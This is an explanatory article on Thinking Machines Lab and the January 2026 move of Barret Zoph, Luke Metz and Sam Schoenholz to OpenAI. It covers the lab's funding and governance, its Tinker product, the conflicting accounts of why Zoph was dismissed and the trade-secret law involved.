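# The January 2026 departures from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI

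## Thinking Machines Lab before January 2026

Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco in February 2025. On 14 January 2026, she dismissed the lab's chief technology officer, Barret Zoph, and announced a successor. Less than an hour after the announcement, OpenAI said it had hired Zoph and two of his colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, according to *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile for the venture firm Contrary (Veeravalli, 2026). Accounts of why this happened conflict, and many come from unnamed sources. The departures also led to predictions that the company would collapse.

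The same week, the newsletter Sources reported in *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people* that Andrea Vallone, who had created and led OpenAI's model policy team, had joined the rival company Anthropic. Model policy is the work of deciding how a model should respond in sensitive situations and training it to respond that way.

Thinking Machines is a neolab, meaning a young, heavily funded company founded to compete with established laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in frontier AI research. Such a company has little to sell in its first year, so its investors are betting mostly on its people.

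### Six co-founders and a founding team

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. By October she was in talks to raise more than $100 million, according to press reports cited in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* (Goldman, 2025). Veeravalli writes that people close to Murati said she had no clear product in mind at that stage, and that she focused on recruiting researchers, especially from OpenAI. One former OpenAI employee explained the appeal: "People who like to do research are being forced to do product."

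The company introduced itself on 18 February 2025 with 29 employees. Goldman counted at least seven who had worked at OpenAI, while Veeravalli puts the number at 20 out of roughly 30. Others came from Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and the French company Mistral. In its statement of aims, Thinking Machines Lab complained that knowledge of how the most advanced systems work was concentrated in a few top laboratories, and that people found those systems hard to adapt to their own needs. It promised to publish its research and code and to take on the much more expensive work of building "models at the frontier of capabilities".

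Lightspeed, a venture firm that invested in the lab, lists six co-founders on its page *Thinking Machines*: Murati as chief executive, Zoph as chief technology officer, John Schulman as chief scientist, and Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz without other titles. Veeravalli and Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* give the same six names. All six had worked at OpenAI. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and stayed there about five months. Weng had been a vice president of research working on safety. Tulloch had spent 11 years at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2023.

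Zoph had been OpenAI's vice president of research for post-training, the training that turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and behaves as intended. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, so it may continue a question with more questions. In post-training, the model typically imitates good example answers and is then rewarded for the better of several answers it produces. This stage shapes much of what users notice about a chatbot, such as its tone, its refusals and its willingness to follow a request. Zoph's team worked on the models behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers, according to NeuronFeed's short online biography, *Barret Zoph*. Before joining OpenAI he was a researcher at Google, for six years according to Storyboard18's *Mira Murati’s thinking machines loses co-founders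 as senior leaders return to OpenAI* and for nearly seven according to NeuronFeed. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) reports that he left OpenAI in the same month as Murati.

Less is on record about the other two, Metz and Schoenholz, who had both worked at OpenAI. Metz had been a research scientist there, and Veeravalli describes him and Tulloch as senior technical staff who worked on large-scale training infrastructure and model evaluation systems. Schoenholz's dblp publication list, *Samuel S. Schoenholz*, includes a 2023 *Nature* article from Google DeepMind on using deep learning to discover new materials.

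Schoenholz was on the founding team, which consisted of the earliest employees, but he was not one of the six official co-founders. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) makes the same distinction. By that count, OpenAI hired two co-founders in January 2026, not three.

### Two billion dollars

Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its seed round, its first large sale of shares to investors. Most seed rounds bring in a few million dollars. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, called Thinking Machines' round the largest ever.

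The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the $2 billion seed round. The company announced the deal on 15 July 2025, and the other investors included the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the venture firm Accel, the software company ServiceNow, the investment arm of Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025). *The $2B Seed Round for Thinking Machines Lab*, from the trade site IoT Evolution World, gives an original target of $1 billion and, citing Business Insider, a minimum of $50 million per investor. The government of Albania, Murati's country of origin, invested $10 million, so any such minimum did not apply to everyone. According to Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*, people familiar with the deal told reporters that some funds stayed out because Murati's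 pitch gave no information about products or finances.

Articles about the company give its value sometimes as $10 billion and sometimes as $12 billion. Both figures describe the same sale. A pre-money valuation is the agreed worth of a company before the new investment goes in, and a post-money valuation is its worth afterwards. In June 2025 Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported close to $2 billion raised at $10 billion "before the investment". In July the company announced a valuation of $12 billion. The sum is simple:

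$10 billion (pre-money) + $2 billion (new investment) = $12 billion (post-money)

On ordinary terms, the new investors would own about 16.7 percent of the company ($2 billion of $12 billion). Existing shareholders' stakes would shrink by a sixth, so a co-founder with 6 percent before the round would have 5 percent after it. SiliconANGLE interpreted the change from $10 billion to $12 billion as a price increase during the negotiations, but Bloomberg's wording suggests that the price stayed the same and the $12 billion included the new cash. The remaining $10 billion was an estimate of what the team and its plans were worth, when the company had not yet released a product.

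### Murati's vote

The terms gave Murati unusual control. Documents for potential investors, which The Information described in spring 2025, gave her as many board votes as all the other directors combined, plus one, so she could win any vote alone. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other directors would have four in total.

According to Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, The Information also reported that the founding team would hold shares with 100 times the voting weight of standard ones. The extra weight would apply when shareholders vote, for example to elect directors, and not to votes on the board itself. Founders who held a tenth of the shares would cast about 92 percent of the shareholder votes. Thinking Machines declined to comment to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz did not reply. The documents predate the close of the round,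 so the final contract may differ.

Investors whom Garfinkle interviewed disagreed about whether this was sensible. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures said that it defeated the purpose of a board, since the other directors would have no real say in decisions such as when to sell the company. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, who had seen only one other such clause in 25 years of investing, thought it solved a real problem. Investors gain board seats as a company raises more money, and can eventually outnumber the founders. Murati served as interim chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023, when its directors briefly removed Sam Altman. Under the reported terms, the directors of Thinking Machines could not remove her if she voted against it.

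Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures explained why an investor might accept all this. He reasoned that a large company such as Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars just to acquire the team, and that investors usually hold a liquidation preference, a right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. Investors therefore seemed likely to recover their money at worst, and at best would own an early stake in the next Google. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the team staying together. If a rival can hire the researchers one at a time, it doesn't need to buy the company, and the investors receive nothing from the hiring.

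### Tinker

In October 2025, the company released Tinker, its only product before January 2026, to a limited group of users. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task or set of examples.

A customer first chooses an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for others to download, run and alter. At launch, the models ranged from small ones to Qwen-235B-A22B, a very large Chinese model, and a customer could switch between them by changing one line of code. The customer then supplies the data, such as a set of chemistry problems, and chooses the loss function, the formula that measures how far the model's output is from what the customer wants. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users control the algorithm, and code behind the scenes handles the hardware.

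The customer's program, which can run on a laptop, then sends commands to Thinking Machines' computers. Thinking Machines Lab named two of these commands in its launch announcement. The command "forward_backward" runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error and calculates how to change the trainable parameters to reduce it. The command "sample" has the model generate text. A customer can use these to write most post-training methods. To teach by example, the program repeatedly sends good answers through "forward_backward". For reinforcement learning, it calls "sample" to get several attempts at a problem, scores them by a rule the customer has written, and uses the scores to make the better attempts more likely.

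Thinking Machines splits the work across many processors, schedules it alongside other customers' jobs and restarts it when a machine fails. Before such services existed, a research group had to rent and configure a cluster of processors itself, and Veeravalli notes that hardware faults often made jobs fail midway.

The service keeps costs down with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. Suppose one layer of the model is a table of numbers W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million parameters. Full fine-tuning would adjust all of them. LoRA freezes W and trains two smaller tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and the layer then computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold 131,072 parameters, less than 1 percent of the number in W. Because the original model stays the same for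 everyone, many customers can train their own add-ons on the same pool of machines. "LoRA Without Regret", by Schulman and colleagues, addresses the concern that such a small add-on might learn less than full fine-tuning. It was one of four research posts that the company published on its blog, *Connectionism*, in September and October 2025. Veeravalli summarises it as showing that LoRA can match full fine-tuning.

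Tinker's first users were research groups. A Princeton team trained models to prove mathematical theorems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a model on tasks in AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its operators. A Stanford chemistry group raised a model's accuracy on its reasoning problems from 15 to 50 percent, according to Veeravalli. Tinker was free at first, and the company planned to charge for it later.

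A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. To train one, a developer starts with random parameters, gathers trillions of words of text and adjusts every parameter over weeks or months on thousands of processors. A Tinker customer starts with a model that another company has already trained. Tinker therefore drew on the co-founders' knowledge of post-training and infrastructure, but it did not put Thinking Machines in competition with OpenAI's own models. People close to the company told Sources in January 2026 that it had not been training a foundation model and lacked a clear product strategy. One former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff described similar frustrations to Kahn and Goldman, but said the company had recently resolved them. The company's own models came later in 2026.

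### Meta's approach and Tulloch's departure

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached Murati in 2025 about buying the company, but the talks did not get far, according to people who spoke to Sources. According to The Next Web (2026), Zuckerberg reportedly offered about $1 billion and was turned down. That price seems low for a company that had raised twice as much in cash by July, so if Zuckerberg did offer it, he most likely did so before the seed round closed.

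Meta then made offers to the staff. It had already hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of another neolab, Safe Superintelligence. Meta's offers were attractive partly because of how neolabs pay people. Much of a researcher's pay is equity, meaning shares or options to buy shares later at a fixed price, which the employee comes to own over time on a vesting schedule. A common schedule in Silicon Valley runs for four years and gives nothing to a person who leaves within the first. Unvested equity is a reason to stay if the employee expects it to be worth more than a rival's offer, but Kahn and Goldman point out that this reason can be weak at a young company. Google and Meta have given AI researchers large grants that vest quickly, and because both companies are publicly traded, recipients can sell the shares, sometimes within months. An employee of Thinking Machines would probably have to wait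 years for a sale of the company or a stock-market listing, which might never come.

Meta approached a number of the company's researchers in the summer of 2025 and, by Veeravalli's account, all of them turned it down. Tulloch was among them, but he later changed his mind. *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta* (Hagey and Bobrowsky, 2025) reported that he told colleagues on Friday 10 October that he was leaving, and that the company confirmed the next day that he was going to Meta. A spokeswoman said he had decided "to pursue a different path for personal reasons".

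Press reports put Meta's offer to Tulloch at up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta had called that figure "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. If both this figure and the reported bid for Thinking Machines were accurate, Meta valued Tulloch at 1.5 times as much as the whole company, including him. At least one of the numbers is probably wrong or isn't a firm price. It might, for example, be the most a package could pay if Meta's shares rose steeply.

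Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave, eight months after the launch. Soumith Chintala, who co-created PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models, joined the company in November. By then Murati was discussing a second funding round with investors, at a valuation of around $50 billion.

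## Three days in January: the meeting, the dismissal and the return to OpenAI

On Monday 12 January 2026, Murati met Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, who had all worked with her at OpenAI. By Wednesday evening all three had left her company and OpenAI had announced that it was hiring them. Most of the public record of those days consists of two posts on X, one by Murati and one by an OpenAI executive. Reporters' accounts of what happened in private relied mainly on unnamed sources, a leaked memo and Zoph's later statements to the Wall Street Journal.

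### Monday's meeting

The New York Times reported in *The Drama at Thinking Machines* (2026) that Schoenholz asked Murati to join the meeting. It said the three men had become deeply unhappy with the company's direction. Thinking Machines lagged behind its rivals in releasing products and was struggling to raise money at the $50 billion valuation it wanted. The three had urged Murati to strike a deal with another company. Meta had discussed buying Thinking Machines, and Murati had grown closer to the chief executive of Anthropic, but no deal followed.

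The Wall Street Journal reported that Zoph and two colleagues argued that he should have more decision-making power, according to The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*. Murati responded by asking why he hadn't been doing his job in recent months. Zoph told the Journal that the company never gave him performance or unethical conduct as a reason for dismissing him, and that any suggestion otherwise was "false and defamatory". The Independent does not name the two colleagues, but the Times' list of those present suggests that they were Metz and Schoenholz.

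The two newspapers could easily be describing the same argument. People who want a company to sell itself or merge have reason to ask for more say in its decisions if the chief executive hasn't done so. But the Journal's phrase is vague, and could mean either authority over research and products, which a chief executive can delegate, or a larger role in deciding the company's future. Neither newspaper cites a named participant's account of the conversation, so the exact words, including Murati's question, are uncertain.

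Under the reported terms of the seed round, Murati could outvote all the other directors together. American company law ordinarily requires a board to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so if the final contract kept those terms, she could have blocked one even if every other director supported it. Her three colleagues would therefore have had to persuade her to agree to a merger, but she could not use her votes to stop them from leaving.

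OpenAI was already recruiting them by then. The Times reported that Zoph had been talking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, since October about going back, without Murati's knowledge. OpenAI said publicly on Wednesday that the hiring effort had begun "several weeks" earlier. The two accounts are compatible, since a conversation in October could have become a firm plan in December to hire three people. But only the shorter period is on the record, and it comes from the company that did the hiring.

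The overlap makes Monday's meeting harder to interpret. The three may have been trying one last time to change the company before deciding whether to leave, or they may have largely decided already. Zoph told Murati on Monday that he was "considering leaving", according to an internal OpenAI memo that Kahn and Goldman quote from a Bloomberg report. This slightly favours the first interpretation, but the memo came from his new employer and does not specify whether he told her during the meeting or separately.

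The published accounts then move to Wednesday, when Murati dismissed him.

### Wednesday's all-hands meeting

Murati told the staff about Zoph's departure at an all-hands meeting on Wednesday 14 January. The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that she said she had fired him for poor performance and for speaking with competitors. Zoph disputes that account of his dismissal.

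According to the same person, while Murati was still meeting with staff to explain the loss of one senior colleague, Metz and Schoenholz each posted a message on the company's Slack saying they were quitting. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, which relays The Information's story, adds that the resignations reportedly caught her off guard.

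The scene is the best-known detail of the episode, but it depends on a single unnamed source. The outcome is much better established, because OpenAI named both men as new hires that day. Despite the timing of their messages, they probably did not resign only in protest at what they had just heard, since OpenAI said it had been arranging to hire them for weeks. The dismissal may still have determined when they announced their resignations.

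No one seriously disputes that Murati fired Zoph, but her reasons are contested. Her public post used the milder phrase "parted ways", while Zoph told the Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving".

### Two posts on X

News of the dismissal became public before either company announced anything. Gizmodo credits the reporter Kylie Robison with first reporting, from unnamed sources, that Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph over "unethical conduct", an accusation he rejects. Kahn and Goldman say Robison's report, in the technology publication Core Memory, concerned what Murati had told her staff. The staff therefore heard before the public did, and the all-hands meeting probably came before all of the day's public news, though Robison's sources may instead have been describing an internal statement that Murati also gave employees.

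Murati then opened a post on X with "We have parted ways with Barret Zoph" and named Soumith Chintala as the new chief technology officer, according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026). She called Chintala "a brilliant and seasoned leader" and a major contributor to the team.

Chintala had been at the company for only about two months, but Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* describes him as a Meta veteran. Zoph had made his name in post-training, whereas Chintala was best known for PyTorch, a tool for researchers, and his background suited a company whose only product was Tinker. By naming a successor in the same message, Murati also avoided leaving the post visibly empty while she was trying to raise money.

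About an hour later, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, announced on X that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were joining OpenAI. "This has been in the works for several weeks," she wrote, "and we're thrilled to have them join the team." The Information puts the gap between the posts at an hour, Gizmodo at roughly an hour, and Veeravalli at less than an hour.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026), which quotes Simo's post and describes Murati's, is stamped 1:32 a.m. UTC on 15 January, or 5:32 p.m. on Wednesday in San Francisco. If the text was complete at that time, Murati posted no later than about 4:30 p.m. in California. The news reached readers in Europe on Thursday, which is one reason some accounts date it to 15 January.

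The short gap also supports part of Simo's statement. A company can't easily recruit three researchers, agree on their terms and decide who they will report to in an hour. OpenAI must have done much of this before Murati's post, whenever the talks began. But the gap doesn't show whether Zoph had accepted an offer by Monday, or how much Murati knew when she dismissed him.

California law helps explain how a chief technology officer could move to a direct competitor on the day he lost his job. In many places, an employer can use a non-compete clause to stop a departing employee from joining a rival for some months, but California refuses to enforce almost all such clauses. Employees who leave must still protect their former employer's confidential information, but they can usually start work elsewhere at once.

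Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in The Information that several of Murati's investors told her on Wednesday night that the announcement had also caught them completely off guard.

### Who left, and whom they would report to

Only Zoph was clearly both a co-founder and an executive, though news stories often describe all three men as co-founders or as executives. Schoenholz was neither, although the Times' account of Monday's meeting suggests he had considerable influence.

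| | Position at Thinking Machines | How he left | Reports to at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barret Zoph | Co-founder and chief technology officer | Dismissed by Murati | Fidji Simo |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | Resigned | Barret Zoph |
| Sam Schoenholz | Researcher on the founding team | Resigned | Barret Zoph |

Counting Tulloch, who was already at Meta, three of the six co-founders had left within 11 months of the launch. Neowin's statement that Schulman was the only key founder remaining omits Murati. It also omits Lilian Weng, whom the same article lists among the founders without reporting that she had left.

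The reporting lines attracted attention because OpenAI has a head of research, Mark Chen, and none of the three would work for him. Simo leads the company's product efforts. Zoph and Metz had both held research posts when they were last at OpenAI. Thinking Machines had appealed to OpenAI's staff partly as an escape from product work, and three of the people who moved there were now returning to OpenAI's product side.

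Kahn and Goldman suggest two explanations. The three may have wanted to build products and do more applied research than they could at Thinking Machines, which would fit the frustration over slow releases that the Times reported. The second explanation, which comes from an unnamed former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines employees, is that Simo may have acted opportunistically to disrupt Murati's fundraising, since venture investors dislike seeing founding team members leave. Both could be true, because a company can want particular researchers and also welcome the damage to a competitor.

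The reporting lines support the first explanation more than the second. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to weaken Thinking Machines, it could have placed the three anywhere, including under Chen. A product role also suits Zoph's specialty, post-training, the part of model research closest to what customers see.

Even so, an organisation chart is weak evidence of anyone's motives, and this one was incomplete. Simo did not fully describe the jobs that Wednesday. According to Neowin, she said OpenAI would share more about the three men's roles in the coming months.

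## Why Zoph was dismissed: the conflicting accounts

Murati gave no reason for the dismissal in her public post. When Kahn and Goldman asked Thinking Machines, OpenAI and Zoph about it that week, none of them would answer on the record. The only public accounts of Murati's reasons come from unnamed people, who told reporters what she had said inside the company or what they believed had happened.

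Much of the coverage does not distinguish between what Murati told her employees and whether it was accurate. Reporters could check her words with anyone who attended the all-hands meeting, but far fewer people could know whether the accusations were true. Of those people, only Zoph has answered the accusations in a statement to the press.

### "Unethical conduct"

The phrase comes from Kylie Robison's report for Core Memory, which attributed it to Murati's remarks to her staff. The Information reported the same phrase soon afterwards, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, who may also have spoken to Core Memory.

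Neither report explained what the conduct was. Later stories offered three possibilities: that Zoph had passed confidential information to competitors, held secret job talks with them, or been untruthful about a relationship with a colleague. No published account firmly establishes which of these Murati meant.

Zoph replied several days later, telling the Wall Street Journal that Thinking Machines had never cited to him "any performance reasons or any unethical conduct on my part" as the reason for his termination, and that "any suggestion otherwise" was false and defamatory.

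### Confidential information

In the most serious specific allegation, an unnamed source close to the company accused Zoph of giving the company's confidential information to competitors. The accusation appeared in Wired's first report on the departures, and the technology writer Siegler quotes the passage in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab*. Wired said it could not verify the claim with Zoph, who did not immediately respond.

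The passage doesn't specify what the information was, which competitors received it, when, or how the company found out. The source was close to Thinking Machines, and so may have had access to real evidence or may simply have been loyal to one side of the dispute. On 15 January Sources stated the allegation more firmly, summarising Wired as reporting that Zoph "committed misconduct that led to his firing", including sharing confidential information, without mentioning that Wired had been unable to verify the claim.

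In his statement to the Journal, Zoph does not explicitly mention confidential information. But giving an employer's secrets to a rival would be unethical conduct by any ordinary standard, so he also disputes that the company dismissed him for that reason.

Siegler suspected that the allegation was a harsh description of something ordinary. Zoph had clearly been in contact with OpenAI, and Siegler suggested that Thinking Machines might, at a stretch, have treated even his willingness to leave as confidential information. On this theory, Murati heard that Zoph might quit, fired him first and added an accusation of misconduct to justify the firing. Siegler said he was speculating without inside knowledge. He also disclosed that he was a former partner at GV, a venture firm that invested in Thinking Machines after he left.

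Employment and share agreements often distinguish between an ordinary dismissal and one "for cause", meaning for serious misconduct. A person dismissed for cause may lose severance pay or rights to shares, so both Zoph and the company could have had a financial interest in how the company described his exit. But Zoph's contract is not public, and none of these accounts reports that the company formally dismissed him for cause.

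### Poor performance and talks with competitors

The Information's first report cited "unethical conduct", but its later, fuller account of the all-hands meeting says Murati gave the reasons as poor performance and speaking with competitors. The Journal, as relayed by The Independent, reported that Murati told employees in an internal statement that there were issues with both Zoph's performance and his conduct, which helps to reconcile the two accounts. Different people may have remembered different parts of what she said, or Murati may have said one thing aloud and another in writing.

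The Journal's sources said Murati had worried for months about Zoph's productivity. They said he took a break from work in the summer of 2025 and returned in July to a new role with fewer responsibilities, as a technical contributor, who does research or engineering and does not manage people. Zoph still held the title of chief technology officer, so his title apparently did not match his duties for some time.

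Zoph doesn't dispute that his role changed, but he told the Journal that managers commonly return to individual work. He said he did so for two months and took part in several projects during that time. He also said he took time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family.

If the two months began in July, they ended around September. Murati reportedly asked on 12 January why Zoph had not been doing his job "in recent months", which would mean roughly the autumn and early winter. His family circumstances could explain part of that period, but his published remarks don't account for most of the autumn. The accusation also lacks detail. None of the reports mentions a missed deadline, a poor review or a written warning, evidence that would show whether the company was dissatisfied with his work before he talked of leaving.

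The two colleagues who backed Zoph's request for more power on 12 January probably didn't consider him idle, which is slight evidence in his favour. But if they were Metz and Schoenholz, they were about to follow him to OpenAI, so they weren't neutral.

The claim that Zoph had been speaking with competitors is much better supported. OpenAI said it had been arranging the hires for several weeks, and the New York Times reported that Zoph had been talking to Altman since October. On 17 January, Siegler noted other reports that Zoph had also been talking to Meta. Zoph does not deny any of these conversations in his published statement. It is unclear whether he did anything improper in them and whether Murati fired him because of them.

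### The relationship and the loss of trust

Within days, Wired and the Wall Street Journal linked the dismissal to an earlier relationship between Zoph and a colleague. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Murati discovered in the summer of 2025 that Zoph was dating a more junior employee, who did not report to him. The sources said Zoph at first denied the relationship, and that he and the employee later confirmed it. It had begun when they worked at OpenAI. The employee has since left Thinking Machines.

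Zoph does not directly address the relationship in the remarks to the Journal that The Independent quotes. But if the relationship is what Murati meant by unethical conduct, his denial applies to the suggestion that the company dismissed him because of it.

Companies often ask senior staff to disclose a relationship with a junior colleague even if neither manages the other, because an executive can influence pay, promotion and project assignments outside his own team. The reports do not establish whether Thinking Machines had such a rule. A co-founder's false answer to the chief executive about a relationship would be a separate problem, because she might then trust him less on other subjects, including whether he was talking to competitors.

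The dates make it unlikely that the relationship alone led to the dismissal. If Zoph was back from his break in July, Murati must have learned of the relationship by then, about six months before she fired him, and she kept him as chief technology officer throughout. Losing a co-founder would have been awkward that summer, when the company was completing its $2 billion seed round, but she was also trying to raise money in January. Something else must have changed, and the obvious candidate is what Zoph told her on 12 January.

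The relationship could still have contributed indirectly to the dismissal. According to the reports that Siegler summarised, the confrontation over it may have led Zoph to start looking for other jobs. If so, the talks with competitors that became a reason for firing him resulted from his breakdown in relations with Murati. The reported dates fit this account, since the confrontation took place by July and the conversations with Altman began in October. But unnamed people are interpreting his motives here, and a researcher with Zoph's record would have had attractive offers in 2025 however well he got on with Murati.

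### Simo's memo

OpenAI gave its version in a 14 January memo from Fidji Simo to its staff. Alex Heath of Sources saw the memo, and Bloomberg and Wired also reported its contents, so its wording is better established than anything Murati said privately. Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving and that "she fired him today". Simo acknowledged that employees might have seen reports that Thinking Machines had fired him for "unethical reasons", and added, "We do not share these concerns."

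Simo did not write that the accusations were false. Her sentence would be accurate if OpenAI had investigated them and found nothing, if it knew about the conduct and thought it unimportant, or if it simply believed Zoph. She did not specify which conduct she meant, and public reports had barely described any by then.

OpenAI also had a stake in the matter, having just hired Zoph to report directly to Simo. If he had given confidential information to competitors, OpenAI was an obvious possible recipient, and admitting concern could have been legally awkward. The memo is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was content to employ him, but weak evidence about what he had done. Its most useful part is the plain statement that Zoph told Murati on Monday that he might leave. Zoph could have confirmed that firsthand, and no published account from Murati's side contradicts it.

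### Which statements can both be true

Several of the apparent contradictions disappear on a close reading. For example, Wednesday's resignations reportedly caught Murati off guard, but Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was "considering leaving". Both could be true, since Murati could have known this without knowing that he would go to OpenAI, that he would go at once or that two colleagues would go with him.

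The Times reported that Zoph talked with Altman without Murati's knowledge, yet she reportedly gave his talks with competitors as a reason for firing him. She may have learned of the OpenAI talks between Monday and Wednesday, or she may have known only about talks with another company, such as Meta. Either would fit The Information's account, in which she referred to competitors in general.

Zoph's statement to the Journal, as quoted in The Independent, concerns only what the company cited to him as the reason for his termination. The Independent paraphrases him more broadly as saying the company never raised performance issues with him, which would contradict the report that Murati asked him on Monday why he hadn't been doing his job. The quoted words are compatible with that report, because Murati could have complained about his work on Monday, dismissed him on Wednesday without giving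 a reason and then given her reasons to the staff. California employers can generally dismiss a person without explanation, so that would not be unusual.

Zoph also said that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". This could be true even if the company had older complaints about his work or honesty, because an employer may tolerate a senior person it has doubts about while it hopes to keep him, and stop once he seems likely to go. Simo's memo uses the slightly weaker phrase "considering leaving". If both phrases are exact, the company learned something more definite after the first conversation, and that could have prompted the dismissal.

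Murati reportedly told her staff that Zoph was dismissed for his performance and conduct. Zoph calls that suggestion false, and his emphasis on the timing implies that the real reason was his plan to leave. Both factors may have played a part, but that would still contradict Zoph's denial that performance or conduct was a reason.

Zoph and Wired's source also cannot both be right about whether he gave confidential information to competitors, if his rejection of "unethical conduct" covers that claim. This dispute is about whether something happened, so nobody's state of mind would settle it.

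Dated documents that have not been made public could resolve much of the dispute over motives. A termination letter would show whether the company gave Zoph a reason. Messages sent to the board or lawyers before 12 January would show whether Murati was already planning to remove him. If she was, Zoph's suggestion that his departure caused the dismissal would look much weaker. If the first mention of misconduct came after he said he might leave, Siegler's theory would look stronger.

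The most likely explanation on the available evidence is that Murati already had doubts about Zoph, and that his request for more power and his talk of leaving led her to dismiss him. This would explain both the six-month delay and the two-day rush, but it depends heavily on the Journal's unnamed sources. It could also be true even if Zoph disclosed nothing confidential.

### Job talks and trade secrets

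"Talking to competitors" and "sharing confidential information with competitors" may describe the same conversations in this case, but they are very different legally. California law allows employees to discuss a job with a rival, but not to share their current employer's secrets.

Under American law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. At an AI company, this could include an unpublished training method, the mix of data used to train a model or the results of expensive experiments that failed. A researcher's general skill is not a trade secret. Zoph could tell OpenAI that he had spent a year on post-training and wanted to do more of it, but he could not hand over the details of how an unreleased model was trained.

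Confidential information is a wider category than trade secrets, because an employment contract can protect other facts too. For example, an executive who told a rival that his company's fundraising was going badly might well have broken his contract. The rival would learn nothing about how to build a model, but it might learn when to approach the company's staff. Wired's source used the wider term, so the allegation could be correct even if no one took a trade secret. No published account reports that Zoph said any of these things.

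To show that Zoph disclosed a secret, Thinking Machines would have to identify the information and show that it was valuable and protected. It would also need evidence that he passed it on, such as messages, records of copied files or testimony from someone who received it. Proving that he met Altman several times would not be enough, nor would proving that OpenAI later built something similar, since its own researchers work on the same problems.

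A claim against OpenAI would require still more, as a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI shows. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining secrets through people it had hired from xAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a federal judge in California dismissed the case in June 2026 and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. Even after one revision, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from the former employees. At that stage, before any trial, the judge asks only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim. The published allegation against Zoph is much vaguer than a legal complaint and would not come close to meeting that test.

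Apple made more concrete allegations when it sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026. *Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs* (Constantin, 2026) reports Apple's claim that employees brought prototypes to "show and tell" job interviews. *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets* (Freedman, 2026) reports its claim that OpenAI coached incoming employees on bringing confidential information with them. If Apple can prove that interviewers asked to see unreleased devices, then candidates disclosed confidential information in the interviews themselves, which is quite different from discussing what job they wanted.

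OpenAI contests the case. In August it published a detailed rebuttal that included internal messages and legal correspondence, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). In October it alleged that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI asked the judge for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims.

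Stanford law professor Mark Lemley made the same distinction between hiring and disclosure when he commented on Apple's complaint in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). He said that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. In Zoph's case, the public evidence shows only that OpenAI hired him.

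### No known lawsuit or retraction

As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no lawsuit over the dismissal between Thinking Machines and either Zoph or OpenAI. When Google hired Zoph in August, the Chinese technology site IT之家 attributed his January exit to disagreements with Murati and mentioned neither misconduct nor legal action (*OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发*, 2026).

There is no known retraction either. Siegler's update of 17 January added the reports about the relationship and left the allegation about confidential information in place. It is less clear whether Core Memory or Wired amended their stories. In June, Murati made her first public appearance in 18 months. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) includes a summary of the appearance that lists her company's new models, the 2023 firing of Altman and the lack of structural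 checks on AI, but not Zoph's dismissal.

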